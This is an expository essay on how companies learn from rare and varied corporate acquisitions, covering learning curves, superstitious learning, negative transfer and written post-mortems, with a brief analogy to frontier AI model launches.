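# Learning from rare, dissimilar events: what research on corporate acquisitions found, and how far it applies to frontier AI launches

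## Acquisitions as rare and dissimilar events

An acquisition is the purchase of one company (the target) by another (the acquirer). Firms buy other firms to enter new markets, remove a competitor, save money by pooling operations or get hold of a technology quickly. *Knowledge Codification, Process Routinization, and the Creation of Organizational Capabilities* (Zollo, 1998), a doctoral dissertation on bank mergers, put American spending on mergers and acquisitions in 1996 at $495 billion. Private spending on research and development that year was $185 billion.

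The tenth aeroplane off a production line takes far less labour than the first, and companies that make many acquisitions might likewise be expected to improve with practice. From the 1980s to the mid-1990s, researchers mostly tested that expectation directly, according to Barkema and Schijven's (2008) review of the field, *How do firms learn to make acquisitions*.

### The learning curve

The expectation comes from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against their place in the production sequence. Cost fell steeply at first and then more slowly, and on logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line. Such a line means that labour per aircraft falls by the same percentage each time total output doubles. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, fitted the curve to Boeing's wartime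 B-17 bomber and found a fall of 27.9 per cent per doubling. At that rate, if the first aircraft took 100,000 hours, the second would take about 72,000, the fourth about 52,000 and the tenth about 34,000. Boeing's recorded hours per airframe fell from 142,837 in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944.

Some of that fall may have had little to do with practice. Monthly output rose along with total output for most of the war, and Mishina warns that it is hard to tell from the figures alone how much of the gain came from what the workforce learned and how much from working at a larger scale. Conditions for learning were also unusually good with the B-17. Boeing built almost all of its B-17s in one Seattle plant, delivered 362 of them in the peak month, and treated the last three versions internally as a single model. Wright's original claim was also limited to a given model of aeroplane made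 in a given plant, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out.

Theories of how organisations learn often assume that a task recurs frequently, and in a form similar enough for people to carry over what they did last time. Zollo and Winter, in *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, attribute this assumption to the fact that the great majority of available studies were of manufacturing.

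### From choosing a target to merging it

An acquirer first screens possible targets and estimates what each would be worth under its own ownership. Before committing, it carries out due diligence, in which accountants, lawyers and technical staff check the target's books, contracts, debts and systems for problems. The acquirer then uses what they find in negotiating the price.

The price paid makes it harder to learn from an acquisition's result. If a target would save any of several bidders $50 million, competition between them will tend to raise the price by that amount, and the gain will go to the seller. Zollo, following an argument by the management scholar Jay Barney, notes that the winner profits only if the target is worth more to it than to any rival. An acquirer can therefore choose sensibly, manage the merger well and still earn no unusual return for its shareholders.

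Once the purchase is agreed, the acquirer begins integration, the work of merging the target's systems, products, staff and procedures into its own. It must decide how far to take this. Graebner, Heimeriks and colleagues describe a range of approaches in *The Process of Post-Merger Integration*. Under "holding", the target carries on almost unchanged. Under "preservation", the two firms work together in selected areas and otherwise stay separate, while "absorption" consolidates them completely. The acquirer must also decide how many of the target's managers to replace. Zollo treats this as a separate choice, because an acquirer can replace the managers of a business it leaves separate, or merge the target thoroughly while keeping most of its managers.

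Each of these choices constrains others. A bank that buys a rival has to pick one set of computer systems, and that choice limits which of the target's accounts and loans it can keep offering, which in turn affects the branches and staff it needs. *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) attributes the difficulty of making these choices to the number of interdependent decisions that fall within a very short period. Managers must decide how closely to align every function and product division while they are also drawing up a new organisational structure and settling who reports to whom.

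The decisions can also affect performance in opposite directions. Zollo's dissertation describes a study by Shanley of 16 types of post-acquisition decision in 51 large acquisitions. Replacing the target's chief executive and top managers was associated with worse performance, while changing the target's structure, controls and pay was associated with better performance. An acquirer that did both would see only the combined effect.

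### Four obstacles to learning

*Frequency* is how often a task comes up within a unit of time. A bank processes cheques all day, but its acquisitions are counted by the year, and in many years it makes none. American commercial banking was among the most acquisitive industries of its time, yet 70 of the 250 largest bank holding companies Zollo surveyed in 1996 had made no acquisition since 1985. By the time such a company buys again, some of the people who handled its last purchase may have left.

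*Heterogeneity* is how much the events in a series differ from one another. Zollo and Winter compare a firm that has always bought within its own line of business with one that has bought across many sectors. The second firm will find it harder to draw rules from its past, because it must first work out which earlier purchases the new one resembles. *Learning by Doing in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2022) contrasts the manufacturer A. O. Smith, which moved from car parts into water treatment through a series of moderately sized purchases, with Microsoft, whose $7.2 billion purchase of Nokia's phone business did not pay off. The article uses the contrast to argue that practice helps firms that buy often and in moderation. The two cases also suggest that a company used to purchases like A. O. Smith's could safely assume little about one like Microsoft's.

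*Causal ambiguity* is uncertainty about which actions produced a known result. It grows with the number of sub-tasks, how much they depend on one another, and how much they overlap in time. Banc One, an American bank with long experience of moving acquired banks onto its own computer systems, ran into trouble with a subsidiary in Colorado. The subsidiary had begun moving to new systems before the purchase, and Banc One tried to complete that move and the conversion to its own systems at the same time. A long period of instability and inefficiency followed. Zollo suggests as one explanation that the bank relied too confidently on its established routines. But the overlap of the two conversions might have caused much of the trouble even if the bank had not been overconfident, and a single case can't show how much each cause contributed.

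Banc One knew that the conversion had gone badly, but sometimes managers face *outcome ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about whether the result was good or bad. Suppose a bank buys a smaller competitor, merges the branches, and reports slightly higher profits two years later in a growing economy. Its managers may call the purchase a success, but they do not know what the bank would have earned without it. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009) treats this as the more basic problem, because people cannot sensibly look for the causes of a success or a failure until they know which one they have.

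Frontier model launches may fit the same description. A launch here means the release of an AI developer's new and most capable model, together with the testing and safeguards around it. Each developer has few launches, and each new model can do things the last could not. The people responsible make many connected decisions about testing, safeguards and access in a short time, and the results may be hard to judge afterwards.

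### Why results are hard to read

Outcome ambiguity in acquisitions arises when the target's results can no longer be separated out in the accounts. Before the purchase, the target has its own revenue, costs and profit. If the acquirer keeps it as a separate unit, managers can still track those figures. If the acquirer absorbs it, the target's customers move onto common systems, its staff join existing departments and its costs go into shared budgets. Zollo observes that the target then loses its identity both as an organisation and in the internal accounts. Managers therefore have the least evidence about how their decisions turned out when integration is deepest, which is also when they have the most decisions to make.

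Judgments of an acquisition also depend on when they are made. Reorganizing the business units, products and staff of two merged firms can take years, sometimes decades, and the effects may change along the way. Graebner and colleagues report a study by Puranam, Singh and Zollo in which absorbing the acquired firm into an existing unit delayed its first new product after the purchase but had no significant effect on later launches. A manager could therefore have judged the integration harmful after the first launch but not after looking only at later ones.

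Whether integration worked also depends on how success is measured. In another study in the same review, Puranam and Srikanth used patents to trace what happened to a target's knowledge. Structural integration helped acquirers use what the target already knew but hindered them in using its ability to invent, so the right measure depends on which of these the acquirer had paid for.

### Abnormal returns and accounting ratios

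Researchers who compare hundreds of acquisitions need a measure available for all of them, and most take it from share prices or published accounts.

An *abnormal return* is the acquirer's share return minus the return of a comparable benchmark over the same period. In his study of bank mergers Zollo compared each acquirer, month by month, with a portfolio of listed companies of similar size and a similar ratio of market value to book value, and added up the differences over 36 months. Three months with invented figures show the calculation:

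| Month | Acquirer's return | Benchmark's return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0% | +1.0% | +2.0 points |
| 2 | −1.0% | +0.5% | −1.5 points |
| 3 | +2.0% | +1.0% | +1.0 point |
| Total | | | +1.5 points |

The subtraction removes movements that the acquirer shares with similar companies. It leaves in everything else that happened to the acquirer in those three years, including any further acquisitions, whose 36-month windows will overlap with the first. Small purchases have little effect on the acquirer's return. If the target makes up one-fiftieth of the acquirer's value, even a 20 per cent rise in the target's value raises the acquirer's share price by only 0.4 per cent. Many finance studies avoid the long window by measuring the return over a few days around the announcement. That return reflects what investors think of the price and what they expect of the purchase before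 integration has begun.

Accounting ratios measure reported results instead. The most common is return on assets, which is profit divided by total assets. It reflects earnings rather than market sentiment, but companies report it for long periods, and Zollo preferred share returns partly because they are monthly rather than yearly. An acquisition can also change the ratio even if neither business has changed. For example, a bank with $100 billion of assets and $1 billion of profit has a return of 1 per cent. It issues new shares to buy a bank with $20 billion of assets and $100 million of profit, a return of 0.5 per cent. Ignoring accounting adjustments, the combined bank earns $1.1 billion on $120 billion of assets, a return of about 0.92 per cent. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the merged bank with the two earlier banks combined, but they still cannot see what each would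 have earned without the merger.

The two kinds of measure sometimes give different results. According to Graebner and colleagues, two studies by Zollo and co-authors found that acquirers which aligned or centralised more of the target's operations had higher returns on assets. For long-term share returns, one study found the same link and another found none. A finding that experience "improves performance" may therefore depend on which measure of performance the researchers used.

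On average, acquisitions turn out poorly for buyers. According to Zollo, share-price studies of the time broadly agreed that the target's shareholders gain substantially while the acquirer's roughly break even, although in one very large sample acquirers lost about 10 per cent over five years. A study of about 6,000 acquisitions that used accounting figures found that the acquired businesses tended to do worse after the purchase. Zollo concluded that the variation around the average deserved more attention than the average. If some acquirers regularly do better than others, one possible reason is skill gained from earlier purchases.

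### Experience, discussion and writing

One of several ways to build such skill is *experience accumulation*, which is learning from having done the task before, kept in people's memories and habits. It takes little effort beyond the work itself, but it requires that the same people stay, can tell when performance has slipped, and have a reason to respond. A company that rarely makes acquisitions and cannot tell how well they went lacks the first two conditions.

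*Articulation* is talking through what happened and why, as in a debriefing after integration. People who each saw one part of the process can compare accounts and challenge each other's explanations. This takes time, and Zollo and Winter point out the paradox that a team busier with acquisitions has more to discuss but less time to discuss it.

*Codification* is putting lessons into written tools such as manuals, checklists, models and post-mortem reports. A checklist may list only what to do, while a fuller manual also explains how, and some documents also give the reasons. Most of these tools are meant to guide the next piece of work, and only some, such as post-mortems, are meant to explain the last one. Zollo and Winter argue that writing even a plain manual can teach the people who write it, because they have to state what works and under which conditions, and that this matters most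 when events are few, varied and hard to interpret. Researchers can also observe discussion and writing separately from experience. *Capability Development in Infrequent Organizational Processes* (Vuori, Laamanen and Zollo, 2023), for example, traces how managers in several acquiring companies shared, recorded and used what they knew.

Corning and Hewlett-Packard both had strong reputations for managing strategic alliances, which, like acquisitions, are infrequent deals, but their approaches differed widely. Corning chose not to write its methods down and relied on experience and apprenticeship. Hewlett-Packard built a database of its past alliances, asked for a written post-mortem on each, condensed the lessons into a binder of about 400 pages and ran workshops open to any of its managers. Zollo and Winter judged both successful in hindsight, though they thought Corning's approach was more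 vulnerable to experienced staff leaving.

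## Theory: why a few varied events mislead and how writing lessons down could help

### Small samples

An acquirer that has used two practices five times each knows very little about which is better. Suppose one way of handling integration succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Managers who don't know these rates try each practice five times and count the successes. In about 36 per cent of such comparisons, the worse practice will do at least as well as the better one, tying in about 20 per cent and coming out ahead in about 16 per cent.

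To get the 36 per cent, take each number of successes the better practice might have, and multiply its probability by the chance that the worse practice has at least as many:

| Successes in five uses of the better practice | Probability | Chance that the worse practice has at least as many | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 96.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 81.3% | 10.7% |
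| 3 | 30.9% | 50.0% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Total | | | about 36% |

More trials would help, but the number needed is far beyond most acquirers. Researchers commonly want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that reports a non-existent one only 5 per cent of the time. The number of uses of each practice that this takes is roughly

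n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

Here 0.6 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 per cent and 80 per cent standards. Two practices at 93 uses each require 186 acquisitions, which would take more than 46 years at four a year. The formula also assumes that managers can tell a success from a failure and that only the practice affects the odds, which is seldom true of acquisitions.

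People tend not to allow for any of this. In *Organizational Learning*, a review of how organisations turn past experience into routines, Levitt and March (1988) note that individuals pay too little attention to sample size, overestimate the probability of whatever actually happened, and assume that big effects must have big causes. Organisations add to the problem by changing their practices often, which alters a situation before anyone has understood it. Levitt and March suggest that fewer or smaller changes would often help, although organisations would then learn less about the alternatives.

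A company can also learn from other companies' experience, through consultants, trade associations or staff who change employers. Levitt and March warn that companies overestimate how much this adds when the cases are not independent. For example, if the results of ten acquisitions are correlated at 0.2 with one another, their average carries about as much information as the average of 3.6 independent acquisitions (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)). Such a correlation could arise because the buyers all used the same consultants or bought in the same boom. Some of what a company hears from others may even repeat what it told them earlier.

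### Getting more out of one event

An organisation with few events to learn from can try to learn more from each. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organisations do this in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*. A summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality groups the methods into two strategies: experiencing an event more richly, and simulating experience that the organisation never had. March and colleagues cautioned that people in an organisation need both to agree on what an event meant and to be right about it, and that the methods guarantee neither.

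Richer study means treating an event as a detailed story instead of a single data point. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends this for commercial aviation, where accidents have become so rare that an industry learning mainly from them would seldom learn anything. An acquirer can do the same, because one bank merger may involve converting forty branches, retaining or losing several hundred staff and making a dozen decisions about which products to keep, and the acquirer can observe the results of many of these separately.

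Detailed stories are risky because they offer many possible causes. Suppose a team looks back at five acquisitions, three successful and two failed, and lists ten features of each, such as whether the target was family-owned or whether the deal closed before the summer. If none of the features had any effect, and each was as likely to be present as absent in any deal, a given feature would still line up perfectly with success or failure one time in sixteen. The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is about 48 per cent, so the team may easily find a pattern that fits every case it knows purely by chance.

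Near misses give organizations more events to learn from. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, a paper on industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, defines near-miss errors as unintended and potentially preventable deviations that turn out to do no harm, and treats them as early warnings of weaknesses in a system. An acquirer has a near miss when, for example, its lawyers discover a large undisclosed claim against the target the day before signing. Managers could conclude that due diligence works, since it caught the claim, or that it almost failed, and the event alone doesn't show which conclusion is right.

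Near misses also cause no damage that would oblige anyone to write them up. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, most of the nurses interviewed said they never reported near misses at the unit level. They warned colleagues over the messaging service WeChat, which kept people alert but left no record that staff could easily consult later.

Managers can go further and construct hypothetical histories, which are accounts of what would have happened if some detail had been different. For example, they might consider whether the product would have shipped if the target's chief engineer had accepted a rival's offer. Levitt and March think this is particularly useful after rare events with grave consequences, because arguments over blame and legal liability distort the study of what really happened. People may discuss an imagined event more freely. But the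 method also introduces errors, because managers build the imagined history from their existing beliefs about causes. It can reveal a belief that nobody had stated, but not whether that belief is true. Zollo and Winter add that near-miss and scenario analysis both take considerable thought and probably depend on written output to make the assumptions explicit.

### Superstitious learning

Small samples do more damage when managers are too confident in what they have learned from them, as they often are. Levitt and March use the term superstitious learning for cases where the experience of having learned "is compelling, but the connections between actions and outcomes are misspecified".

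The idea goes back to an experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, published in 1948. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper offered food for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird did. Six of eight birds developed a clear ritual. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner thought each bird happened to be doing something when food arrived, did it more often as a result, and so was more likely to be doing it when food next came.

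That explanation may be wrong. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) studied such behaviour and concluded that it probably develops from pigeons' normal feeding behaviour, which frequent food and the surroundings bring out. If so, the birds had not learned an accidental link.

In *Superstitious behavior in humans*, Ono (1987) ran a comparable test on 20 undergraduates. Each sat in front of three levers and three coloured signals and received points on a schedule unrelated to anything the student did. Nobody told the students to perform any particular action. Three of the 20 developed persistent superstitious behaviour, so it can happen in people, but most of the students in this experiment did not develop it.

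Levitt and March base their argument about organisations on situations in which managers' judgement of success hardly depends on what they did, so the argument does not rely on the evidence from pigeons. In very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine produces a failure. If 90 per cent of acquisitions succeed in a boom regardless of how the acquirer handles them, a company with a useless practice has a 59 per cent chance of five successes in a row. After such a run, the company will keep the practice and may teach it to new staff. In very bad times, every routine appears to fail, so the company keeps switching in search of one that works.

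Targets can have the same effect. A company that resets its target each year to roughly its latest result will beat or miss it almost by chance. If every firm in an industry aims for the industry average, some are likely to stay above it for years and others below, and those above will credit their success to whatever routines they happened to adopt early.

Superstitious learning can also be political. Levitt and March observe that leaders tend to credit their own actions for successes and blame other people or outside forces for failures, while their opponents do the reverse. When a policy fails, its advocates tend to argue that nobody pursued it hard enough. After a disappointing merger, two groups of managers may therefore sincerely disagree about whether integration went too far or not far enough.

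A company can read its results correctly and still stick with an inferior procedure, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. The company gets good at the procedure through use, tries a better one, does badly at first because it lacks practice, and goes back. Its comparison was accurate at the time, but it reflected the company's skill with each procedure as well as the procedure's merit. Zollo's confidence trap is a different problem, in which confidence grows faster than competence. He examined this pattern in his survey of US banks.

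### Negative transfer

Negative transfer is worse performance caused by applying a lesson from one event to another that it does not fit. It can happen even when the lesson was correct for the first event. For example, a bank may have learned correctly that it should move an acquired bank's customers onto its own systems within months. If it then buys a firm of financial advisers and treats it the same way, the advisers may leave and take their clients with them.

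How much harm this does depends on how varied the purchases are and whether the buyer can tell which ones a rule fits. Suppose a rule saves $10 million when it fits and costs $30 million when it does not. A company that buys only within its own line of business might find that the rule fits 90 per cent of the time, so always following it would gain an average of $6 million per acquisition. If a company's purchases are so varied that the rule fits only 60 per cent of them, always following it would lose an average of $6 million. The second company could also gain an average of $6 million per acquisition if it used the rule only where it fits. To do that, it would need to know the conditions under which the rule holds, and a company can follow a rule out of habit without knowing them.

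Zollo and Winter call this problem "inappropriate generalizations". They argue that only deliberate effort can reduce it, because someone has to work out how differences between events change the link between actions and results.

### Three ways to learn, in order of cost

In *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities*, the published version of their working paper, Zollo and Winter (2002) set out to explain how a company acquires a "dynamic capability", a stable way of creating and revising its operating routines. For example, a company follows an operating routine when it ships an order. If it regularly reviews how it ships orders, in much the same way each time, it has a dynamic capability. A company that improvises well through a series of crises does not have one in their sense, because its way of adapting is not stable.

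They describe organisational knowledge as moving through a cycle. People propose new ways of doing something, the organisation chooses one and spreads it to other places, and repetition turns it into habit. As a task becomes automatic, the people who do it lose track of why they do it that way, and even experts may struggle to explain it. Repeating the task in varied settings also produces a lot of new information about what works, but they think nobody can use that information until someone sorts and analyses it.

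Discussion (articulation) and writing (codification) contribute most at the selection step, while experience accumulation contributes most when habits form. Zollo and Winter rank experience accumulation as taking the least effort of the three, followed by articulation. Codification takes the most because the team has to meet and talk, then also write a document or decide whether and how to revise an existing one.

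They argue that whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the task. They offer three hypotheses, each comparing deliberate learning with experience alone.

The rarer the task, the greater the advantage of discussion and writing over experience. One reason is that people remember what worked last week better than what worked four years ago. The other is that a team can hold a review after each acquisition, but not after each of a thousand daily transactions without neglecting the transactions. Zollo and Winter expect every form of learning to become much less effective as events become rare. They expect the largest drop in learning from experience, so codification works better than experience for rare events, though not for frequent ones. A company that writes careful reviews of its three acquisitions may therefore still learn little from them, and the hypothesis would be correct as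 long as it learned more than it would have by relying on memory.

In this theory, writing lessons down has a greater advantage over relying on experience when the task is more varied, because people may apply a lesson to a case it doesn't fit. A company that has bought businesses in many industries would therefore gain more from detailed post-mortems than from simply relying on its group of acquisition experts.

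Their third hypothesis extends the advantage to tasks with high causal ambiguity because, they argue, careful analysis can recover some of the links between actions and results that experience leaves obscure. This hypothesis is the least secure of the three, since a team may well write down the wrong explanation when causes are obscure, and outcome ambiguity makes that more likely. A mistaken lesson in a manual can then remain in use after the people who would have doubted it have left.

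Early evidence for the ordering was thin. Zollo and Winter cite a study by Walston of about 1,000 American hospitals that had reorganised their work processes. Hospitals that had developed written guidelines and coordination tools were better able to cut costs, but experience of an earlier reorganisation made no difference. In manufacturing, where tasks recur more often, Mukherjee, Lapré and Van Wassenhove found that deliberate analysis and practical experience were equally important in getting quality improvements adopted. Together, these findings fit the hypothesis about frequency, but the studies measured different outcomes in different industries, and hospitals that write good guidelines may be better run in other ways.

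### The act of writing

Zollo and Winter emphasize what people learn by writing a manual. They also accept the more common argument that a manual is useful to its readers, because it spreads good practice, helps people coordinate and survives staff turnover.

In a debriefing, a manager can say that a systems conversion went badly "because we rushed it", and everyone can agree. To write an instruction for the next acquisition, the team has to state how many months are enough, which tasks may overlap and for what kind of target. In doing so, it may find that two members had different tasks in mind, or that an equally fast conversion two years earlier went well. Zollo and Winter compare this to drafting a research paper, where the author has to set out each step of the argument and discovers unnoticed assumptions. They expect a group that writes guidelines to understand success and failure much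 better than a group that swaps "war stories".

A bank will have thick manuals on opening accounts and wiring money but none on buying another bank, because managers judge a manual by how often people will use it. They conclude that if much of the benefit goes to the people writing the manual, as they write it, one for a rare and varied task could be worth producing even if hardly anyone opened it again.

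Who writes the manual should then matter a great deal. An acquirer that pays consultants to write its integration manual gets the document but misses most of the thinking. The manual's contents also matter, for people who join later. Levitt and March point out that routines pass on the lessons of history without the history itself. Someone who reads only "convert all systems within six months" can't tell whether the rule was meant for branch banks or advisory firms. A manual that also records the cases behind each rule, and the reasons for it, gives readers a chance to notice when the rule doesn't fit their acquisition.

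### The case against detailed codification

The simplest objection to writing down lessons from rare events is that they may be used too seldom to justify the effort. If a manual takes 600 hours to write and saves 30 hours per use, it takes twenty uses to recover the time. A bank opens twenty accounts in a morning, but it may need a decade to make twenty acquisitions. Zollo and Winter concede in a footnote that frequent tasks would seem to justify the one-time effort best, provided people follow the procedure. Their reply has to rest on what people learn by writing the manual. Writing is worthwhile if the value of that learning plus the savings from later use exceeds the effort. For a rare event the savings are small, so the learning must make up nearly all the difference. If the people who write the manual learn only a modest amount, there is little reason to codify rare events.

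People also have to spend these hours when integration has exhausted them, because the lessons are freshest just when they most want to move on. *How can health systems sustain lessons drawn from emergency contexts?*, a study of Colombia, criticises Levitt and March for taking the motivation to learn for granted, and reports that burnout and staff turnover hindered further learning after a crisis.

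Writing lessons down can also create inertia. Once a procedure is official, people need permission or nerve to depart from it, and they may keep following it after conditions have changed. Levitt and March similarly argue that because systems that retrieve an organisation's routines automatically are reliable, they remove the accidental experiments that happen when people misremember the rule. Zollo and Winter allow for an optimal amount of formalisation, beyond which the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and admit that poor codification gives bad results.

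Written rules do not always make companies rigid, however. *The Merits of Playing It by the Book* surveyed German multinationals and related their management practices to learning behaviours, from noticing early market signals to integrating new knowledge. Companies with more formal rules scored consistently higher on these behaviours, contrary to the paper's hypothesis. Companies whose work was more repetitive scored lower, as did those that concentrated decisions at the top. The study did not measure whether companies performed rare tasks better, so it is stronger evidence against the general claim that rules cause inertia than it is for writing acquisition manuals.

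Another line of research supports deliberate learning but favors simple rules over detailed routines when conditions change quickly. In *Dynamic Capabilities: What Are They?* (2000), Kathleen Eisenhardt and Jeffrey Martin argued that detailed, analytical routines suit markets that change at a moderate and fairly predictable pace. In very fast-changing markets, they found that effective companies relied on a few simple rules, which set limits or priorities and left people to work out the rest from current information. Christopher Bingham and Eisenhardt followed this up in *Rational Heuristics* (2011), a study of young technology firms entering foreign countries. Much of what the firms learned from experience took the form of short rules of thumb. They added rules as they went and later dropped the less useful ones.

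There is some statistical reason to prefer short rules when a company has made few acquisitions. A detailed manual distinguishes many situations, and such a company has seen hardly any of them. Five yes-or-no features, such as whether the target is foreign or whether its founder is staying, define 32 kinds of acquisition, and five purchases can cover at most five. The manual's advice for the other 27 or more is extrapolation. A short rule such as "name the new management team before the deal closes" makes fewer claims and can be based on all past purchases together. But it may be too crude. A rule that ignores whether the target is a branch bank or a firm of advisers risks negative transfer that a longer manual could have prevented.

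The two camps partly agree, since simple rules still require people to reflect on what happened, and a company can write them down. They differ over how much detail is worth keeping. For fast-moving industries, Eisenhardt and Martin favoured simple rules, while Zollo and Winter tentatively suggested that Hewlett-Packard's extensive documentation might work better than Corning's reliance on experience. Zollo and Winter's hypotheses concern how often a task comes up and how much it varies, whereas Eisenhardt and Martin focused on how fast the market changes. For example, a regional bank may buy rarely even though its market is stable, and a software company may buy every month in a turbulent one.

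### Evidence that would decide between them

If Zollo and Winter's hypotheses are right, companies that write lessons down should have a larger advantage over equally experienced companies that don't when acquisitions are rarer, more varied or harder to interpret. Finding that companies with written tools make better acquisitions on average would not be enough to support this, since well-managed companies may both write more and buy better. If the advantage is the same for all acquisitions, or larger for routine ones, good general management or the benefit of reusing written tools would explain it better.

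Researchers need to measure length and detail separately. If they record only whether a company has a manual, they will put a one-page list of rules and a 400-page binder in the same category. If the advocates of simple rules are right, the short list should work at least as well as the binder when the market is changing quickly, particularly on purchases unlike those the rules were written for. If detail helps as intended, companies whose manuals state conditions and reasons should make fewer mistakes on those same unusual purchases. If the inertia argument is right, the manual's age should matter, because an unrevised manual would do more harm as new targets become less like old ones.

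An experiment could test the claim that the act of writing itself teaches. After a task, some teams would write their own guidelines, others would receive guidelines written by another team, and a third group would spend the same time in discussion. All would then do a new task that partly resembled the first. If writing itself teaches, the teams that wrote guidelines should do best, even without consulting them. If the teams that received guidelines do equally well, the value lies in the document, and the case for writing at length about events that rarely recur is much weaker.

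## Studies of deal records: number and similarity of past acquisitions

Commercial databases of acquisitions list the buyer, the target, the date, the industry and often the price, but not whether the buyer held a debriefing afterwards or wrote anything down. Researchers can use these records to study whether companies make better acquisitions when they have made more of them before or have made similar ones, but they can't observe whether or how a company learned from those deals.

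### From a list of deals to a regression

Researchers usually take each purchase in their sample as a focal deal, meaning the one whose result they want to explain. They record that result, most often the acquirer's abnormal return over a few days around the announcement, along with the number and kind of acquisitions the same company had made before. A regression then estimates how the result tends to vary with each factor when the others stay the same. A simple version is

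abnormal return = a + b₁N + b₂N² + b₃S + controls

Here N is the number of earlier acquisitions and S is a score for how closely the target resembles the earlier targets. The controls include the acquirer's size and whether it paid in cash or shares. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is zero, each additional acquisition is associated with the same improvement in results. The squared term allows the relationship to curve, so more experience can be associated with worse results at some levels of experience and better results at others.

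Researchers also have to decide how to measure experience. Langosch and Tumlinson, in *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, note that some count only purchases in the two years before the deal being studied, while others go back more than 18 years. Most count every earlier purchase equally. About a tenth use the logarithm of the count, so going from one purchase to two adds as much experience as going from ten to twenty. That is closer to the learning curve for aeroplanes, where each doubling of output brought a similar saving.

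The first studies linked acquisition experience to better performance, but their samples were narrow. Jang and Daniliuc describe two of them in *The impact of organisational and managerial acquisition experience on M&A performance*. Fowler and Schmidt (1989) found the link among 42 manufacturers that made acquisitions between 1975 and 1979, and Bruton and colleagues (1994) found it for companies in financial distress.

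### Worse before better

In *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999) examined a larger sample of 449 acquisitions from 1980 to 1992. They counted as experience only purchases within the United States of targets with more than $10 million in assets. They found a U-shaped relation between experience and performance, in which companies with a little experience did worse than both beginners and companies with a lot.

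Invented coefficients show what such a curve implies. If b₁ is −0.6 and b₂ is 0.05, the expected return differs from a first-time buyer's as follows:

| Earlier acquisitions | Difference from a first-time buyer |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.0 points |
| 4 | −1.6 points |
| 6 | −1.8 points |
| 8 | −1.6 points |
| 12 | 0 |
| 14 | +1.4 points |

On this curve, a company needs twelve acquisitions to return to its initial performance. A company that makes one acquisition every other year would take 24 years, and many companies would stop acquiring while experience was still hurting their performance.

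Haleblian and Finkelstein also found that acquisitions performed better when the targets were more like the acquirer's earlier targets. They explained both results with a theory from the psychology of learning. An animal that has learned to press a lever when it sees a green light will often press it for a blue light too, which psychologists call generalisation. With more training it learns which lights bring food, which they call discrimination. On this theory, a company making its first acquisition has no lesson of its own to misapply. After one or two acquisitions it has a lesson but little idea of its limits, so it applies the lesson to targets that are too different. After many, it can tell which targets the lesson fits.

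Langosch and Tumlinson's example was the tobacco company Philip Morris. It bought a controlling interest in Miller Brewing Company for $130 million in 1969, according to the company history *Miller Brewing Company*, and took over the remaining shares the next year. Miller did well under its new owner. In the late 1970s Philip Morris bought 7-Up. Its managers thought 7-Up was "reasonably similar" to Miller's beers, and they tried the same integration and marketing strategies. Langosch and Tumlinson write that Philip Morris lost $25 million and sold the business within five years.

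*Think Again*, a book about poor decisions by executives, describes a similar case at the food company Quaker. Its chief executive, William Smithburg, had made a successful acquisition in 1983, the sports drink Gatorade. He later bought Snapple, which made iced tea and fruit drinks, and Quaker sold it after three years for $1.4 billion less than it had paid.

Both stories show how negative transfer could happen, but they are weak evidence that it is common. People look for misapplied lessons after a purchase has failed, so these stories leave out companies that successfully applied their formula to a new business. Philip Morris was also not a beginner when it bought 7-Up, having already bought two packaging and paper companies in 1957, the Mission Viejo Company in 1972, and Miller. Its failure fits the idea that managers over-generalise, but fits less well with the idea that they do so mainly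 when they have little experience.

Langosch and Tumlinson raise a broader objection. A negative average effect means that experience regularly leads companies to do the wrong thing and that they do not learn to ignore it, which is harder to accept than managers sometimes misapplying a lesson. It is hard to believe of a company on its twentieth acquisition, but easier to believe of one on its second or third, which has had few chances to see a lesson fail and may be unable to tell that it did. The objection therefore counts less against the falling part of the U than against any claim that experience harms acquirers in general.

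The rising part of the U depends on the companies with the most acquisitions, which are relatively few in any sample. A curve with a squared term must also turn upwards somewhere if it falls steeply and then less steeply, so the fitted curve could look like a U even if performance really fell over the first few acquisitions and then levelled off. A stronger test would check whether performance still rises with experience among only the most experienced acquirers.

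### Which earlier acquisitions help

A simpler way to look for negative transfer is to compare a company's first acquisition with its second, as *Understanding acquisition performance* (Finkelstein and Haleblian, 2002) did with data from 96 organisations. The second acquisitions performed worse than the first, particularly when the two targets came from different industries, as would be expected if companies applied lessons from the first that did not fit the second. Targets in industries similar to the acquirer's own did better.

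The same pattern would also appear if buying in an unfamiliar industry is harder. Suppose a chemicals company buys another chemicals company and then a hotel chain. The hotel purchase may go badly because managers treat the hotels like chemical plants, or because nobody at the company knows anything about hotels. A comparison with a chemicals company whose first acquisition was a hotel chain would help separate these explanations, because that company would know just as little about hotels but have no lesson from an earlier acquisition to misapply.

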